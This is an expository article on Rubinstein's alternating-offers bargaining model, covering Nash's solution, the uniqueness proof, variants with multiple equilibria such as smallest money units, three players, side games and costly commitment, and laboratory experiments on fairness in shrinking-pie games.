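# Rubinstein's alternating-offers bargaining model and its limits in multi-issue negotiation

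## The bargaining problem and the rules of alternating offers

In alternating-offers bargaining, two parties take turns proposing a deal. The party that receives a proposal either accepts it, which ends the talks, or rejects it and makes a counterproposal. People haggle this way in street markets, and some software negotiates this way for its users. Economists know the procedure best from a 1982 article by the game theorist Ariel Rubinstein. He proved that when two perfectly rational, fully informed players divide a single sum this way, and both lose something with every delay, there is exactly one rational outcome and they reach it immediately. Many real negotiations don't meet those conditions because they cover several issues (items to be settled, such as price or delivery date), have deadlines, and involve parties who hide their limits from each other.

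### Why rationality does not fix the price

Muthoo (2000), in *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory*, gives the example of Aruna, who would sell her house for £50,000 or more, and Mohan, who would pay up to £70,000 for it. These limits are their reservation values, the worst deal each would accept. Any price in between leaves both better off than no sale. The £20,000 between the limits is the surplus, often called the pie, and the price determines how they share it.

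Suppose that both are rational, that each knows the other's limit, and that they have settled on £60,000. Aruna could have insisted on more, because she knows Mohan would have paid £61,000 rather than lose the house. But Mohan could have insisted on paying less, because he knows she would have taken £59,000 rather than lose the sale. The same problem arises at £52,000 and at £68,000. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, observed that whatever price the two name, one or both of them would have given more ground if pressed, and the opponent is aware of this. In his words, "There is no resting place." Economists long explained the outcome with a vague notion of "bargaining ability". Even John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, attributed it to psychological traits outside their model, according to a survey by Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), *Noncooperative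 Models of Bargaining*.

### The protocol and the model

One way out is to write down exactly how the two parties talk to each other. The alternating-offers protocol, in the form that Rubinstein used, has these rules:

1. Party 1 opens by proposing a deal.
2. Party 2 accepts or rejects. If it accepts, the deal takes effect at that moment and the talks are over.
3. If party 2 rejects, it makes a counter-offer one round later, and party 1 accepts or rejects in its turn. The roles keep alternating.
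4. Past offers bind nobody. A party may demand more in the fifth round than it did in the third.
5. There is no last round. If nobody ever accepts, the outcome is perpetual disagreement.

Other versions change the ending, by setting a deadline or by allowing a party to quit.

The rules are now used well outside economics. The textbook *Principles of Automated Negotiation* (2014) describes the protocol as arguably the most influential in the literature on negotiation, and *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations* (2025) treats it as the standard for negotiation between two software agents. For three or more agents, researchers mostly use an extension called the stacked alternating offers protocol, in which any agent may accept the latest offer or make a new one. *A Survey on Bilateral Multi-Round Cloud-SLA Negotiation Strategies* (2025) found that Rubinstein's protocol is also one of two that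 dominate research on automated contracts for cloud computing. One version used in that research adds a message confirming the acceptance. Most of the surveyed papers give no reason for choosing the protocol.

The five rules of alternating offers may need little justification, since turn-taking is a natural way to organise a conversation, but they do not determine what anybody will offer. Predicting the offers requires a model, which adds assumptions about preferences (what each party wants, and how much it loses by waiting), information (who knows what) and rationality (how the parties choose). Rubinstein's model combines the rules with strong assumptions of all three kinds. An engineer can adopt the rules without the assumptions, and an experiment in which people violate the assumptions is not evidence against the rules.

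### Preferences and information

Game theorists express a party's preferences as utilities, numbers that are higher for outcomes the party prefers. In *The Bargaining Problem*, the mathematician John Nash (1950) used numbers that also cover gambles, and illustrated them with cars. Someone might be indifferent between a Buick for certain and a coin toss between a Cadillac and no car. If no car has utility 0 and the Cadillac 1, the Buick must have utility 0.5. Multiplying all three numbers by ten would describe the same preferences, so a gain of 12 on one person's scale is not necessarily a greater benefit than a gain of 5 on another's.

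The model represents impatience with a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 by which the value of a share is multiplied for each round of delay. With a discount factor of 0.9, a gain of £10,000 is worth £9,000 today if it arrives one round from now, and £8,100 if it arrives in two. A more patient party has a factor closer to 1. If delay didn't reduce the value of a deal, Aruna could ask for £69,000 and Mohan could offer £51,000 every morning, and neither would have a reason to settle. If the two are equally impatient, Muthoo expects them to split the surplus and trade at about £60,000. If Mohan needs a home desperately and Aruna is in no hurry, the price ends up near £69,000.

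An outside option is what a party can get by leaving the negotiation. If another buyer makes Aruna a fixed offer of £59,000, her reservation value rises to that amount, since she will no longer take less from Mohan. Muthoo argues that the price Mohan pays nevertheless stays at £60,000. Aruna can threaten to sell to the other buyer unless Mohan pays more, but he knows that she will still prefer his £60,000 if he refuses. Mohan would have to match an outside offer of £65,000, because she would otherwise take it.

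A deal is Pareto-optimal if no change to it would help one party without hurting the other. When Aruna and Mohan haggle over price alone, every price between their limits is Pareto-optimal, so this criterion doesn't determine which price they should agree on. A failed sale is not Pareto-optimal, and neither is a sale after a week of haggling, because both would have preferred the same price a week earlier. Many more outcomes fail the criterion when the parties have several things to trade, since they can then miss exchanges that would have suited them both.

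The Rubinstein model assumes that each party knows the other's preferences. Often, however, one party has private information, meaning something relevant that only it knows. For example, Aruna may know whether her house is sound while Mohan does not. Mohan can't rely on her saying it is sound, because the owner of an unsound house would say the same, so he may refuse to pay as much as a sound house is worth to its owner. The sale can then fail even when the house is sound and both would have gained from it.

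### Empty threats

Because each party's best move depends on the other's, "rational" still needs a definition. A strategy is a complete plan of what a player will offer and accept after every possible course of the talks. Two strategies form a Nash equilibrium if each is a best reply to the other. This is a weak requirement in bargaining. If Aruna plans to hold out for £65,000 whatever happens, and Mohan plans to pay that much and no more, neither can gain by changing plans alone. The same argument works for £52,000, £69,000 or any other price in the range, so Nash equilibrium leaves the original problem unsolved.

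Some Nash equilibria rest on threats that nobody would carry out. In the ultimatum game, which has a single round of bargaining, player 1 proposes a division of £10 in whole pounds and player 2 accepts or rejects it. If she rejects it, both get nothing. Suppose player 2 announces before the game that she will reject anything below £5. If player 1 believes her, he offers £5, and the two plans are a Nash equilibrium because each is a best reply to the other. But if he offers £1 anyway, she has to choose between £1 and nothing, and there is no later round in which a reputation for toughness could help her. If she cares only about her own money, she will accept the £1 despite her threat.

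The economist Reinhard Selten's notion of subgame-perfect equilibrium excludes such threats. It requires the players' strategies to be best replies to each other after every possible history, including those the players never expect to see. Player 2 must therefore accept any positive amount, even £1. If she is offered nothing, she gets nothing whether she accepts or refuses, so either reply is rational. Player 1 therefore offers her nothing if she would accept it, and £1 if she would not. If the players can divide the money as finely as they like, the only equilibrium offer is zero.

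This conclusion depends on player 2 being unable to commit herself in advance. Much of Schelling's essay is about how people make such commitments. In one example, a buyer values a house at $20,000 and wants to pay $16,000. Saying that he will pay no more achieves little if the seller knows what the house is worth to him. So he makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would now cost him $22,000 in all, more than he values the house, so he has good reason to refuse it. Schelling noted that the seller can get around this by offering the third party a small sum to cancel the bet. Binmore and colleagues share his doubts about how often people can really commit themselves, and the protocol as they state it gives the players no way to do so.

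Repeated offers can make player 2's threat to reject an offer credible, because she makes the next offer if she does. The threat is credible whenever the share she can expect one round later, after discounting, is worth more than the share she is offered now. That expected share depends on what player 1 would refuse in that round, which depends on what player 1 can expect in the round after, and so on without end.

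### Nash's solution and Rubinstein's question

Nash had found a way to pick out one deal without describing the talks. He listed conditions that a reasonable agreement between equally skilled bargainers should meet. No other available deal should be better for both. If the situation is symmetric, the two should gain equally. Removing deals they would not have chosen should not change their choice, and neither should rescaling either party's utility, since utility scales are arbitrary. The only rule that satisfies all these conditions chooses the deal with the largest product of the two parties' gains, each measured from the point of no agreement. In Nash's example, Bill and Jack can swap belongings but have no money. Bill gives up a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, worth 8 to him and 9 to Jack. Jack gives up a pen, a toy and a knife, worth 4 to him and 20 to Bill. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains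 5, a product of 60. If Bill kept the ball, the gains would be 14 and 4, a product of 56. If he gave up his box as well as the other four items, the gains would be 8 and 6, a product of 48.

The proof that the conditions force this rule starts by rescaling the utilities so that the deal with the largest product gives each party a gain of exactly 1. No available deal can then have gains that add up to more than 2. If one did, the parties could agree on a lottery between it and the first deal, and with suitable odds the product of their expected gains would exceed the maximum of 1. All the available deals therefore fit inside a larger, symmetric set in which the gains also never add up to more than 2. In that set, only (1, 1) treats the parties symmetrically and leaves no deal that is better for both. Going back to the real set removes only deals that were not chosen, so (1, 1) is the solution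 there too.

When both parties value money at face value, Nash's rule gives them equal profits, which puts the price of Aruna's house at £60,000. The rule becomes hard to apply when the other buyer's fixed offer of £59,000 is available. If "no agreement" means that Aruna sells to that buyer, her gain is measured from £59,000, and equal profits put the price at £64,500. By Muthoo's reasoning about threats, the price stays at £60,000. Nash's conditions don't determine which price is right, because the answer depends on whether Aruna would ever walk away, which in turn depends on when she may leave and what happens if she stays.

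Nash took as given the possible deals and the result of disagreement. Rubinstein modelled the bargaining process itself as a game, in which the parties move in a definite order and each round of delay makes a deal worth less to them. The parties' patience determines the split in his model, whereas their attitudes to risk determine it in Nash's. Osborne and Rubinstein (1990), in *Bargaining and markets*, trace the formal theory of bargaining to Nash's work in the early 1950s and count the explicit modelling of time among the developments of the 1980s.

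Binmore and colleagues regard Nash's rule and games with explicit moves as complementary. Nash's rule is easy to apply but abstract, and a game with explicit moves can show when the rule fits. However, negotiators seldom follow procedures as rigid as those theorists study, and small changes to the procedure can matter a great deal. In the usual version with outside options, a party may leave only after rejecting an offer. Avner Shaked studied a version in which a party may leave after the other side rejects its offer, as a trader on the telephone might. The trader can then present an offer as final, and Shaked found some equilibria in which the other side rightly believes this and others in which it rightly does not. Theorists use these games to try to predict which agreement two rational players will reach. The games have little bearing on which deal would be just or on how to become a better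 haggler.

The Swedish economist Ingolf Ståhl had analysed alternating offers before Rubinstein, by 1972. He dealt mostly with talks that have a limited number of rounds, where one can work out the final round first and reason backwards from it. Rubinstein's model has no final round from which to start this reasoning.

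## Rubinstein's 1982 game of splitting one pie

The pie in Rubinstein's game has size 1, and player 1 makes the first proposal in round 0. Each player cares only about the share they receive and the round in which they receive it, so refused offers don't affect their later preferences. If the players never agree, both get nothing.

### Five assumptions about preferences

Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, did not start from discount factors. He made five more general assumptions about what each player prefers:

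- The pie is desirable. At any given date, a player prefers a larger share to a smaller one.
- Time is valuable. A player prefers a given share sooner rather than later, unless the share is zero, and never prefers perpetual disagreement to a deal.
- Preferences are continuous. A tiny change in a share or an offer never makes a player's ranking jump.
- Preferences are stationary. A player who would rather have 0.5 now than 0.54 one round later would also rather have 0.5 in round 10 than 0.54 in round 11.
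- Compensation for delay rises with the share. The more a player stands to get now, the more extra it takes to make one round of waiting acceptable.

A constant discount factor satisfies all five assumptions. A player with a factor of 0.9 values a share of 0.45 now as much as 0.5 a round later, so the player needs an extra 0.05 to make up for the wait. For a share of 0.9 now, the player would need an extra 0.1, bringing the later share to the whole pie.

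The first four assumptions let us write a player's preferences as the utility of the share, multiplied by a discount factor for each round of delay. But *Bargaining Games*, a chapter of a game theory textbook by Osborne and Rubinstein, points out that any factor between 0 and 1 can represent the same preferences if the utility function is adjusted to match. Saying that a player with a factor of 0.9 is more patient than a player with 0.8 therefore makes sense only if both have the same utility function. They do in the standard version, where each player's utility equals their share of the pie.

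### The theorem

Call the two discount factors d1 and d2. Rubinstein proved that the game has exactly one subgame-perfect equilibrium. In it, player 1 asks for

(1 − d2) / (1 − d1·d2)

and player 2 accepts at once.

The formula comes from two conditions. Suppose that player 1 asks for a share x whenever it is his turn to propose, and that player 2 asks for y whenever it is hers. A proposer has no reason to leave the other player more than that player could get by waiting, and will be refused if he or she leaves less. So each offer should make the responder exactly indifferent:

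1 − x = d2·y

1 − y = d1·x

The left side of each equation is what the responder gets by accepting, and the right side is the present value of refusing and having their own proposal accepted in the next round. Substituting y = 1 − d1·x into the first equation gives x = (1 − d2)/(1 − d1·d2).

If d1 = 0.9 and d2 = 0.8, player 1 asks for 0.2/0.28, or about 0.714, and leaves player 2 with 0.286. Player 2 could refuse and ask for y = 0.1/0.28, or 0.357, one round later, but that is worth only 0.8 × 0.357 = 0.286 to her now. If she makes the first offer, she keeps 0.357 and player 1 gets 0.643. If Aruna's discount factor is 0.9 and Mohan's is 0.8, she gets about £14,290 of their £20,000 surplus when she makes the first offer and £12,860 when he does, so the house sells for £64,290 or £62,860.

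Patience matters more here than moving first. If Mohan's discount factor rose to 0.9 as well, Aruna would get only 0.526 of the pie by moving first. When both players have the same factor d, the first mover's share is 1/(1 + d), which is always more than half but approaches half as d approaches 1. The advantage would be much larger if player 1 made all the offers and player 2 could only accept or refuse. Player 1 would then get the entire pie, however patient player 2 was.

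These strategies form an equilibrium if neither player gains by departing from them once and then returning to them. If player 1 asks for more than 0.714, player 2 refuses, and he gets 0.643 a round later, worth 0.579 now. If he asks for less, she accepts, and he ends up with a smaller share than he could have had. Her refusal of a greedier offer is credible because waiting is worth more to her than such an offer. *Back to Bargaining Basics* (Rasmusen, 2020) describes a proposer who loses nothing by being tougher up to the point where the other side would refuse, and then suddenly loses a great deal. In the paper's alternative model, the expected loss from toughness rises gradually, because each increase makes a breakdown a little more likely.

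### Ruling out every other split

It is harder to show that no other equilibrium exists, since strategies could depend on everything that has happened so far. Rubinstein's proof is difficult, which Rasmusen (2001) attributes to its generality. Most applications use only constant discount factors or fixed costs per round, and simpler proofs exist for those cases. The best known comes from the economists Avner Shaked and John Sutton (1984), in *Involuntary Unemployment as a Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, which studies a firm that can switch between rival workers with some friction.

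Their idea is to put bounds on what each player can get in equilibrium without first finding the equilibrium strategies. Let M1 be the most that player 1 gets in any equilibrium of the game in which he makes the first offer, and m1 the least. Let M2 and m2 be the same amounts for player 2 when she makes the first offer. (Strictly, these are the tightest upper and lower bounds, because we don't yet know that any equilibrium reaches them.)

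1. Player 1 opens. If player 2 refuses, she becomes the opener one round later and gets at most M2, which is worth d2·M2 now. She therefore accepts anything above that amount, and player 1 can count on the rest. So m1 ≥ 1 − d2·M2.
2. Player 2 opens. If player 1 refuses, he gets at least m1 one round later, worth d1·m1 now. Player 2 cannot end up with more than what remains. So M2 ≤ 1 − d1·m1.
3. Combining these gives m1 ≥ 1 − d2·(1 − d1·m1), which rearranges to m1 ≥ (1 − d2)/(1 − d1·d2).
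4. The same reasoning with "most" and "least" exchanged gives M1 ≤ 1 − d2·m2 and m2 ≥ 1 − d1·M1, and therefore M1 ≤ (1 − d2)/(1 − d1·d2).

In every equilibrium, player 1 gets exactly the amount the formula gives, because the least he can get is no smaller than that amount and the most he can get is no larger.

Although the game has no last round to reason back from, player 1's share as opener can be found by repeatedly tightening the bounds on it. Player 2 can never get more than the whole pie, so with the discount factors above, player 1 can count on at least 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 when he opens. Player 2 can therefore never get more than 1 − 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.82 when she opens, which raises player 1's minimum to 1 − 0.8 × 0.82 = 0.344. Another pass raises it to 0.448. Each pass closes 28% of the remaining distance to 0.714, and the same reasoning lowers player 1's maximum to that figure.

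Delay is impossible for a related reason. Player 1 gets 0.714 in every equilibrium, and player 2 can always secure 0.286 by refusing the opening offer. Those amounts add up to the whole pie, so none of its value can have been lost to delay.

In this equilibrium each player makes the same demand every time and applies the same standard to every offer, whatever has happened before. Some theorists assume such constant behaviour for simplicity. Binmore and colleagues object that this also means assuming that players believe each other's behaviour is constant. If player 2 expects player 1 to propose an even split, she must still expect one next time, even if he has demanded 60% every time so far. Rubinstein's theorem does not need this assumption, because it allows players to react to the past and proves that they do not do so in equilibrium.

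### When each round costs a fixed amount

Some costs of delay, such as a lawyer's daily fee or a hotel bill, don't depend on the size of the eventual share. Rubinstein also solved the game in which player 1 pays c1 and player 2 pays c2 for every round without agreement. If c1 is smaller than c2, player 1 gets the whole pie. If c1 is larger, he gets only c2, and player 2 takes the rest.

Suppose the pie is £100 and each round of delay costs player 1 £1 and player 2 £2. If player 1 opens by demanding the whole pie and player 2 refuses, she has to offer him £99 in the next round, since he could reject anything less, pay £1 and then collect £100. That would leave her £1, which is less than the £2 the delay costs her, so she accepts his opening demand. If the costs are reversed, player 2 expects all £100 when she proposes. She will therefore refuse any opening offer below £99, and player 1 keeps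 £1.

The result would be the same if the costs were £1 and £1.01. With discount factors, a small difference in patience leads to a small difference in shares, but here any difference in costs gives the player with the lower cost everything or nearly everything. This is because player 1 is indifferent only if his share as responder is c1 below his share as proposer, while player 2's indifference requires a gap of c2. No pair of proposals can satisfy both conditions unless the costs are equal, so the split goes to an extreme.

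If the costs are equal, any two proposals that differ by that cost satisfy both conditions, and the game has many equilibria. When the cost is less than a third of the pie, some of these equilibria involve rejected offers and delay, even though both players have complete information. Binmore and colleagues add that this delay does not necessarily vanish as the rounds become very short. Fixed costs violate the strict form of the fifth assumption, because a player needs the same compensation for a round's delay regardless of the share's size.

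### Shorter rounds and Nash's solution

In most conversations nobody has to wait a day before making a counter-offer. Let r1 and r2 be the players' discount rates, meaning the proportion of value each loses per unit of time, and let the length of a round be a small number τ. Then d1 is approximately 1 − r1·τ and d2 approximately 1 − r2·τ. In the formula for player 1's share, the numerator is about r2·τ and the denominator about (r1 + r2)·τ. As the rounds get shorter, the share therefore tends to

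r2 / (r1 + r2).

If each round lasts a day and players 1 and 2 have discount factors of 0.9 and 0.8, player 1 gets 0.714 of the pie when making the first offer and 0.643 when responding to it. If the players can make an offer every hour and are as impatient per day as before, these shares become 0.681 and 0.678. As the time between offers approaches zero, both shares approach 0.679, so it no longer matters who makes the first offer. This also removes an awkward feature of the rules, the wait between refusing an offer and making a counteroffer.

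The split depends only on the ratio of the players' discount rates. A player who discounts at 5% a year gets two-thirds of the pie against an opponent who discounts at 10%, and would also get two-thirds if the rates were 0.05% and 0.1%. The difference in patience therefore decides the split even when a delay would barely reduce the pie's value to either player.

Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, used this limit to connect the game to Nash's solution, which picks the deal with the largest product of the players' gains. They compared two versions of alternating offers. In one, impatience pushes the players to settle. In the other, the players don't mind waiting, but each refusal ends the talks permanently with probability p. Each version has a single equilibrium, which approaches Nash's solution as the pressure to settle becomes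 negligible.

In the version with breakdown, suppose that breakdown gives both players zero utility. In equilibrium, player 1's utility from player 2's proposal is 1 − p times his utility from his own, and player 2's utility from player 1's proposal is 1 − p times her utility from her own. The product of the two players' utilities is the same for both proposals, since each product contains the factor 1 − p exactly once. So the two proposals lie on either side of the deal with the largest product, and as p shrinks, they converge on that deal.

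Suppose player 2's utility equals her share, while player 1 is risk-averse and his utility is the square root of his share. With a 10% risk of breakdown, he asks for 0.369 of the pie and she offers him 0.299. The product of their utilities is 0.383 under either proposal. The product reaches its maximum, 0.385, when player 1 gets one-third, and both proposals approach that share as the risk falls. His risk aversion therefore leaves him with one-sixth of the pie less than an even split would give him.

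In the version with impatience, the limit maximises the product of player 1's utility raised to the power 1/r1 and player 2's utility raised to the power 1/r2. The two utilities have equal weight if the players are equally impatient, and otherwise the more patient player's has more. If each player's utility equals their share of the pie, player 1's share is again r2/(r1 + r2).

The two versions also show what should count as "no agreement" in Nash's rule, which was the difficulty with Aruna's outside offer of £59,000. If impatience alone pushes the parties to settle, the right starting point is what they would get by bargaining forever, and with equal patience the price stays at £60,000. If the main pressure is instead the risk that some outside event ends the talks, after which Aruna would sell to the other buyer, the right starting point is £59,000 and the price is £64,500. Binmore and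 colleagues note that economists who model wage talks commonly measure gains from what the parties could get elsewhere, without considering the timing. For bargaining during a strike, the survey recommends starting from each side's income while the strike lasts.

### Many equilibria under full information

The uniqueness proof depends on the proposer's ability to make the responder choose between accepting a deal now and waiting. The responder will accept an offer that is slightly better than the deal they expect by waiting. *Bargaining Games* considers a version in which both players announce proposals at the same moment in each round and agree only if the proposals are compatible. Neither player can then force that choice on the other, and every efficient division becomes an equilibrium outcome. Theorists have found several less drastic changes that have much the same effect, even with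 perfectly rational and fully informed players.

#### A smallest unit of money

van Damme, Selten and Winter (1989), in *Alternating Bid Bargaining with a Smallest Money Unit*, changed only one thing. Money comes in whole cents. Their example is a sum of $50,000, with an interest rate of 10% a year and rounds of one minute. Every division of the $50,000 is then an equilibrium.

If money can't be divided below one cent and offers come a minute apart, any split of $50,000 can be an equilibrium. For example, player 1 might get $10,000 and player 2 $40,000. Each player always proposes this split, accepts anything at least as good and refuses anything worse. The least player 1 can take from player 2 is one cent. If he offers her $39,999.99, she can refuse and expect $40,000 a minute later. Waiting costs her about three-quarters of a cent in interest, so refusing is rational. If money were infinitely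 divisible, he could offer her a tenth of a cent less than $40,000. She would accept, because waiting would cost more, and the original split would not be an equilibrium.

Delay can now be an equilibrium outcome too. Until some agreed round, each proposer demands the whole pie and the other player refuses. If a player departs from this plan, play switches to an equilibrium in which that player gets nothing. This threat is credible because giving one player the whole pie is itself an equilibrium outcome.

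The three theorists doubt that cents or a minute's interest affect real bargaining. They object that Rubinstein's model includes one very weak influence but omits another that counteracts it, which makes the model "an imbalanced idealization". Binmore and colleagues, who had a similar example with a dollar divided into cents, reply that Rubinstein's result remains useful if people distinguish amounts of money more finely than degrees of patience, and they judge that people usually do.

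The indeterminacy depends heavily on the length of a round. Van Damme and colleagues showed that the gap between a player's best and worst equilibrium is smaller than the money unit divided by 1 − d. At 10% a year, this bound is about $876 with hourly rounds and $36.50 with daily ones, which is very little out of $50,000. If the rounds stay the same length and the unit of money shrinks towards zero, every equilibrium converges to Rubinstein's split. The indeterminacy is serious when rounds are very short, which is also when the game leads to Nash's solution. That link therefore holds only if the unit of money shrinks fast enough as the rounds get shorter.

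#### A third player

Shaked found that the equilibrium is also no longer unique when three players divide the pie. Each player takes a turn proposing a division, the other two respond one after the other, and a deal requires both to accept. If the players share a discount factor of at least 0.5, any division can be agreed immediately in equilibrium.

Suppose all three players expect player 1 to get nothing and the others to get half each. Player 1 might try to keep 0.1 and offer the others 0.45 each. Under the equilibrium strategies, if this proposal fails, a player who was offered less than half gets the entire pie in the next round. There is always such a player, since the other two cannot both get half if player 1 keeps anything. With a discount factor of 0.9, the whole pie next round is worth 0.9 now, so that player refuses the 0.45. Player 1 gains nothing and may as well propose the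 original division.

The other two must then be willing to give up the whole pie, and the same device makes them willing. If either asks for a share, the promise of the whole pie passes to another player, who therefore refuses. With only two players, there is no one else to promise it to. A player who is offered nothing can refuse and make an offer that the other prefers to waiting, which is the first step of the squeeze in the uniqueness proof.

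If the players must behave the same way every time, whatever has happened before, only one equilibrium remains. It divides the pie in the proportions 1 : d : d², which at d = 0.9 gives shares of about 0.37, 0.33 and 0.30. With two players this constancy follows from the theorem, but with three it is an extra assumption, open to the objection about beliefs. Programs that negotiate in groups of three or more under the stacked alternating offers protocol therefore cannot rely on Rubinstein's result to predict what a rational opponent would do.

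#### What the players do between offers

Parties often continue to interact while they negotiate. For example, a union that has refused a wage offer can strike or keep working under the old contract. Busch and Wen (1995), in *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model*, added this interaction to Rubinstein's two-player game. The players bargain over how to divide an income of 1 per period, forever. After each refusal, they play a separate game that determines what each earns in that period.

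In one example, the separate game is a prisoner's dilemma. If both players cooperate, each earns 0.4. If only one defects, the defector earns 0.6 and the other loses 0.2. If both defect, neither earns anything. If the players always defect after a refusal, the bargaining works as in Rubinstein's model, and very patient players split the income equally.

But another equilibrium is much better for player 2. Both players still defect after player 1 refuses an offer, but after player 2 refuses one, she defects while he cooperates, so she earns 0.6 and he loses 0.2. He accepts this loss because her next offer is generous enough to make up for it. She makes that offer because otherwise they would return to the equal split, which is worse for her. A period of disagreement after she refuses is therefore worth a net 0.4 to her, and player 1 has to offer her more to avoid it. If the players are very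 patient, his share falls from 0.5 to 0.3. With the roles exchanged, it rises to 0.7. Sufficiently patient players can sustain any division between these two, as well as deals reached only after a delay.

In the ordinary alternating-offers game, nobody can punish a player for accepting, because acceptance ends the game. Here the players can reward or punish a refusal through what they do next, depending on the earlier offers. If they had fixed their behavior in each period of disagreement in advance, the outcome would again be unique, provided that their combined payoff from disagreement never exceeded that from a deal.

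A side game does not always have this effect. Busch and Wen's second example is also a prisoner's dilemma, but the lone defector earns 0.9 while the other player loses 1.1. The refund would cost player 2 more than she gains from the arrangement, and the same is true of every other combination of actions. Mutual defection is therefore the only possible outcome after a refusal, and Rubinstein's split is the only equilibrium.

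#### Players who can bind themselves

Under the rules of alternating offers, a player who has demanded 70% can accept 40% a minute later without penalty. Schelling thought real bargaining was largely about attaching penalties to such retreats. If both players could commit themselves completely, any division could again be an equilibrium.

Dutta (2023), in *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, studied players who can back down from their demands, with a penalty that grows with the amount conceded. In each round, both players announce demands at the same time. If the demands are compatible, the game ends. If they add up to more than the pie, each player decides whether to stick to their demand or accept what the other's demand leaves. If both stick, they try again in the next round, and the delay leaves them worse off, as in Rubinstein's game.

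Suppose the pie is £100 and backing down costs £2 for every pound conceded. Player 2 demands £50 and player 1 demands £60, so the demands exceed the pie by £10. If player 2 concedes, she gets £40 less a cost of £20, which may be better than another round of argument. But if player 1 demands £90, conceding would get her £10 less a cost of £80, so she will certainly hold out. A greedy demand makes the opponent more committed, and Dutta's players must weigh this when choosing their demands.

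This game also has many equilibria. All of them end in an efficient division, some after a delay of limited length. Dutta then considers only renegotiation-proof equilibria, which he uses to model bargainers who are familiar with each other. In these equilibria agreement is immediate, but a range of divisions is still possible. The range narrows to a single division as the penalty for each further concession becomes arbitrarily large. The ratio of the players' gains in that division depends on their discount factors and their relative penalties for backing down. A bargainer benefits from having a higher penalty for conceding.

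The economist Ehud Kalai proposed a rule that divides gains in a fixed proportion, which can give a different result from Nash's. For the risk-averse player in the earlier example, whose utility is the square root of his share, Nash's rule gives one-third of the pie, while equal gains in utility would give him 0.38. An economist who wants a formula for the outcome therefore has to decide whether impatience or costly retreat is the main force in the negotiation. Dutta's sharp prediction also requires much more than the alternating-offers model did, since it holds only for renegotiation-proof equilibria and very high costs.

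### Assumptions that other negotiations drop

All of these variants assume full information and perfect rationality. Rubinstein relaxed the full-information assumption in 1985, in a game where one player does not know which of two types the other is. In practice, several assumptions usually fail together, but each setting below challenges one in particular.

| Assumption in the Rubinstein model | Setting | What changes |
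|---|---|---|
| Players care only about their own share and reason perfectly | Laboratory games | People may care about fairness or look only a few rounds ahead |
| Each player knows the other's preferences | Haggling on eBay | Buyer and seller hide their limits |
| There is no last round | Talks with a deadline | Players can reason backwards from the end |
| There is one pie | Package deals | An offer covers several issues that the parties value differently |
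| One agreement settles everything | Issues settled one at a time | The agenda and partial agreements can affect the result |
| Players choose equilibrium strategies | Competitions between negotiating programs | Programs follow concession strategies against unknown opponents |
| The two players bargain only with each other | Several threads at once | A deal in one thread changes what the others are worth |
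| Offers are precise moves that follow from each player's preferences | Language models as negotiators | A model produces offers and arguments as text |

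## Laboratory games with a shrinking pie

Most experimenters who test alternating offers simulate the cost of delay by shrinking the sum on offer after each refusal. Everyone collects their winnings at the end of the session. If two players start with £10 and each refusal removes 60% of what remains, they bargain over £4 in round two and £1.60 in round three.

Many of the early games also had a known last round, so players could use backward induction, reasoning from that round back to the opening offer. With two rounds, player 2 makes the last offer and can claim the whole £4, because player 1 gets nothing if he refuses. He should therefore open by offering her £4. With three rounds, player 1 makes the last offer and can claim the £1.60. Player 2 has to leave him that much in round two, so she can keep at most £2.40 of the £4, and he needs to offer her only £2.40 at the start. A player who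 believed in even splits would offer £5 in both games.

### "Gamesmen" or "fairmen"

Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1985), in *Testing non-cooperative bargaining theory*, asked whether people bargain as "gamesmen", who exploit their position, or as "fairmen". Their subjects played a two-round game twice. *Backward Induction or Forward Reasoning?* (Berninghaus, Güth and Schosser, 2012) reports that opening offers were close to half the pie the first time and moved clearly towards the backward-induction offer the second time. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton concluded that people learn to play as the theory predicts. Werner Güth and Reinhard Tietz responded with their own experiments and argued that the equilibrium "loses all its predictive power when its payoff implications become socially unacceptable".

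In *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Theory of Bargaining*, Neelin, Sonnenschein and Spiegel (1986) reproduced the two-round result and then added rounds. In each game, most first players offered the value of the second-round pie. In the £10 example, that would be £4 whether the game had two rounds or three. This matches the theory in the two-round game, where the second-round pie is the equilibrium offer by definition, but in the three-round game it is £1.60 more than the theory predicts. The players who seemed to be gamesmen in 1985 may therefore have looked only one round ahead.

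Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1988) published a reply. According to Zwick and Mak's survey *Gaming with Fairness*, the position they developed over these years was that people facing an unfamiliar problem choose equal division as an obvious compromise, then switch to strategic calculation once they understand the game, provided they have enough practice and enough money at stake.

Ochs and Roth (1989) varied the number of rounds and the discount factors to test whether offers would at least move in the predicted direction. They often did not. First offers mostly lay between the equilibrium offer and an equal split.

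### Turning down money to ask for less

Ochs and Roth's subjects refused roughly 15% of first offers in the games that later researchers repeated, and many who refused then made a disadvantageous counter-offer, asking for less money than they had just turned down. In the £10 game, player 2 might refuse £3 and then propose to take £2.50 of the remaining £4. Nobody who cared only about money would do this. But the first deal would have given player 1 £7 and her £3, while the second gives him £1.50 and her £2.50. She may be willing to give up 50p to avoid getting so much less than player 1.

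Ochs and Roth reanalysed the earlier experiments and found similar refusals and counter-offers, including in the data behind the opposing conclusions. They inferred that people dislike being treated unfairly, not that people try to be fair. In their view, proposers look for the smallest offer that the other side will tolerate.

In a later experiment in Jena, Berninghaus and colleagues had 248 people play games of two to five rounds over a pie of 100 points, worth €5. Each refusal carried a risk that the game would end with both players getting nothing. Backward induction predicts opening offers of 36, 24, 24 and 25.5 points in the four games, but the average offers were 44.2, 45.0, 43.3 and 44.8. Responders accepted every offer of 50 or more, about 73% of offers from 40 to 44, and about half of those from 35 to 39. Counting only deals made in the first round, a proposer who offered 40 could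 expect about 44 points, compared with a certain 50 from an even split. A proposer with no interest in fairness can therefore still make a generous opening offer if responders care about fairness.

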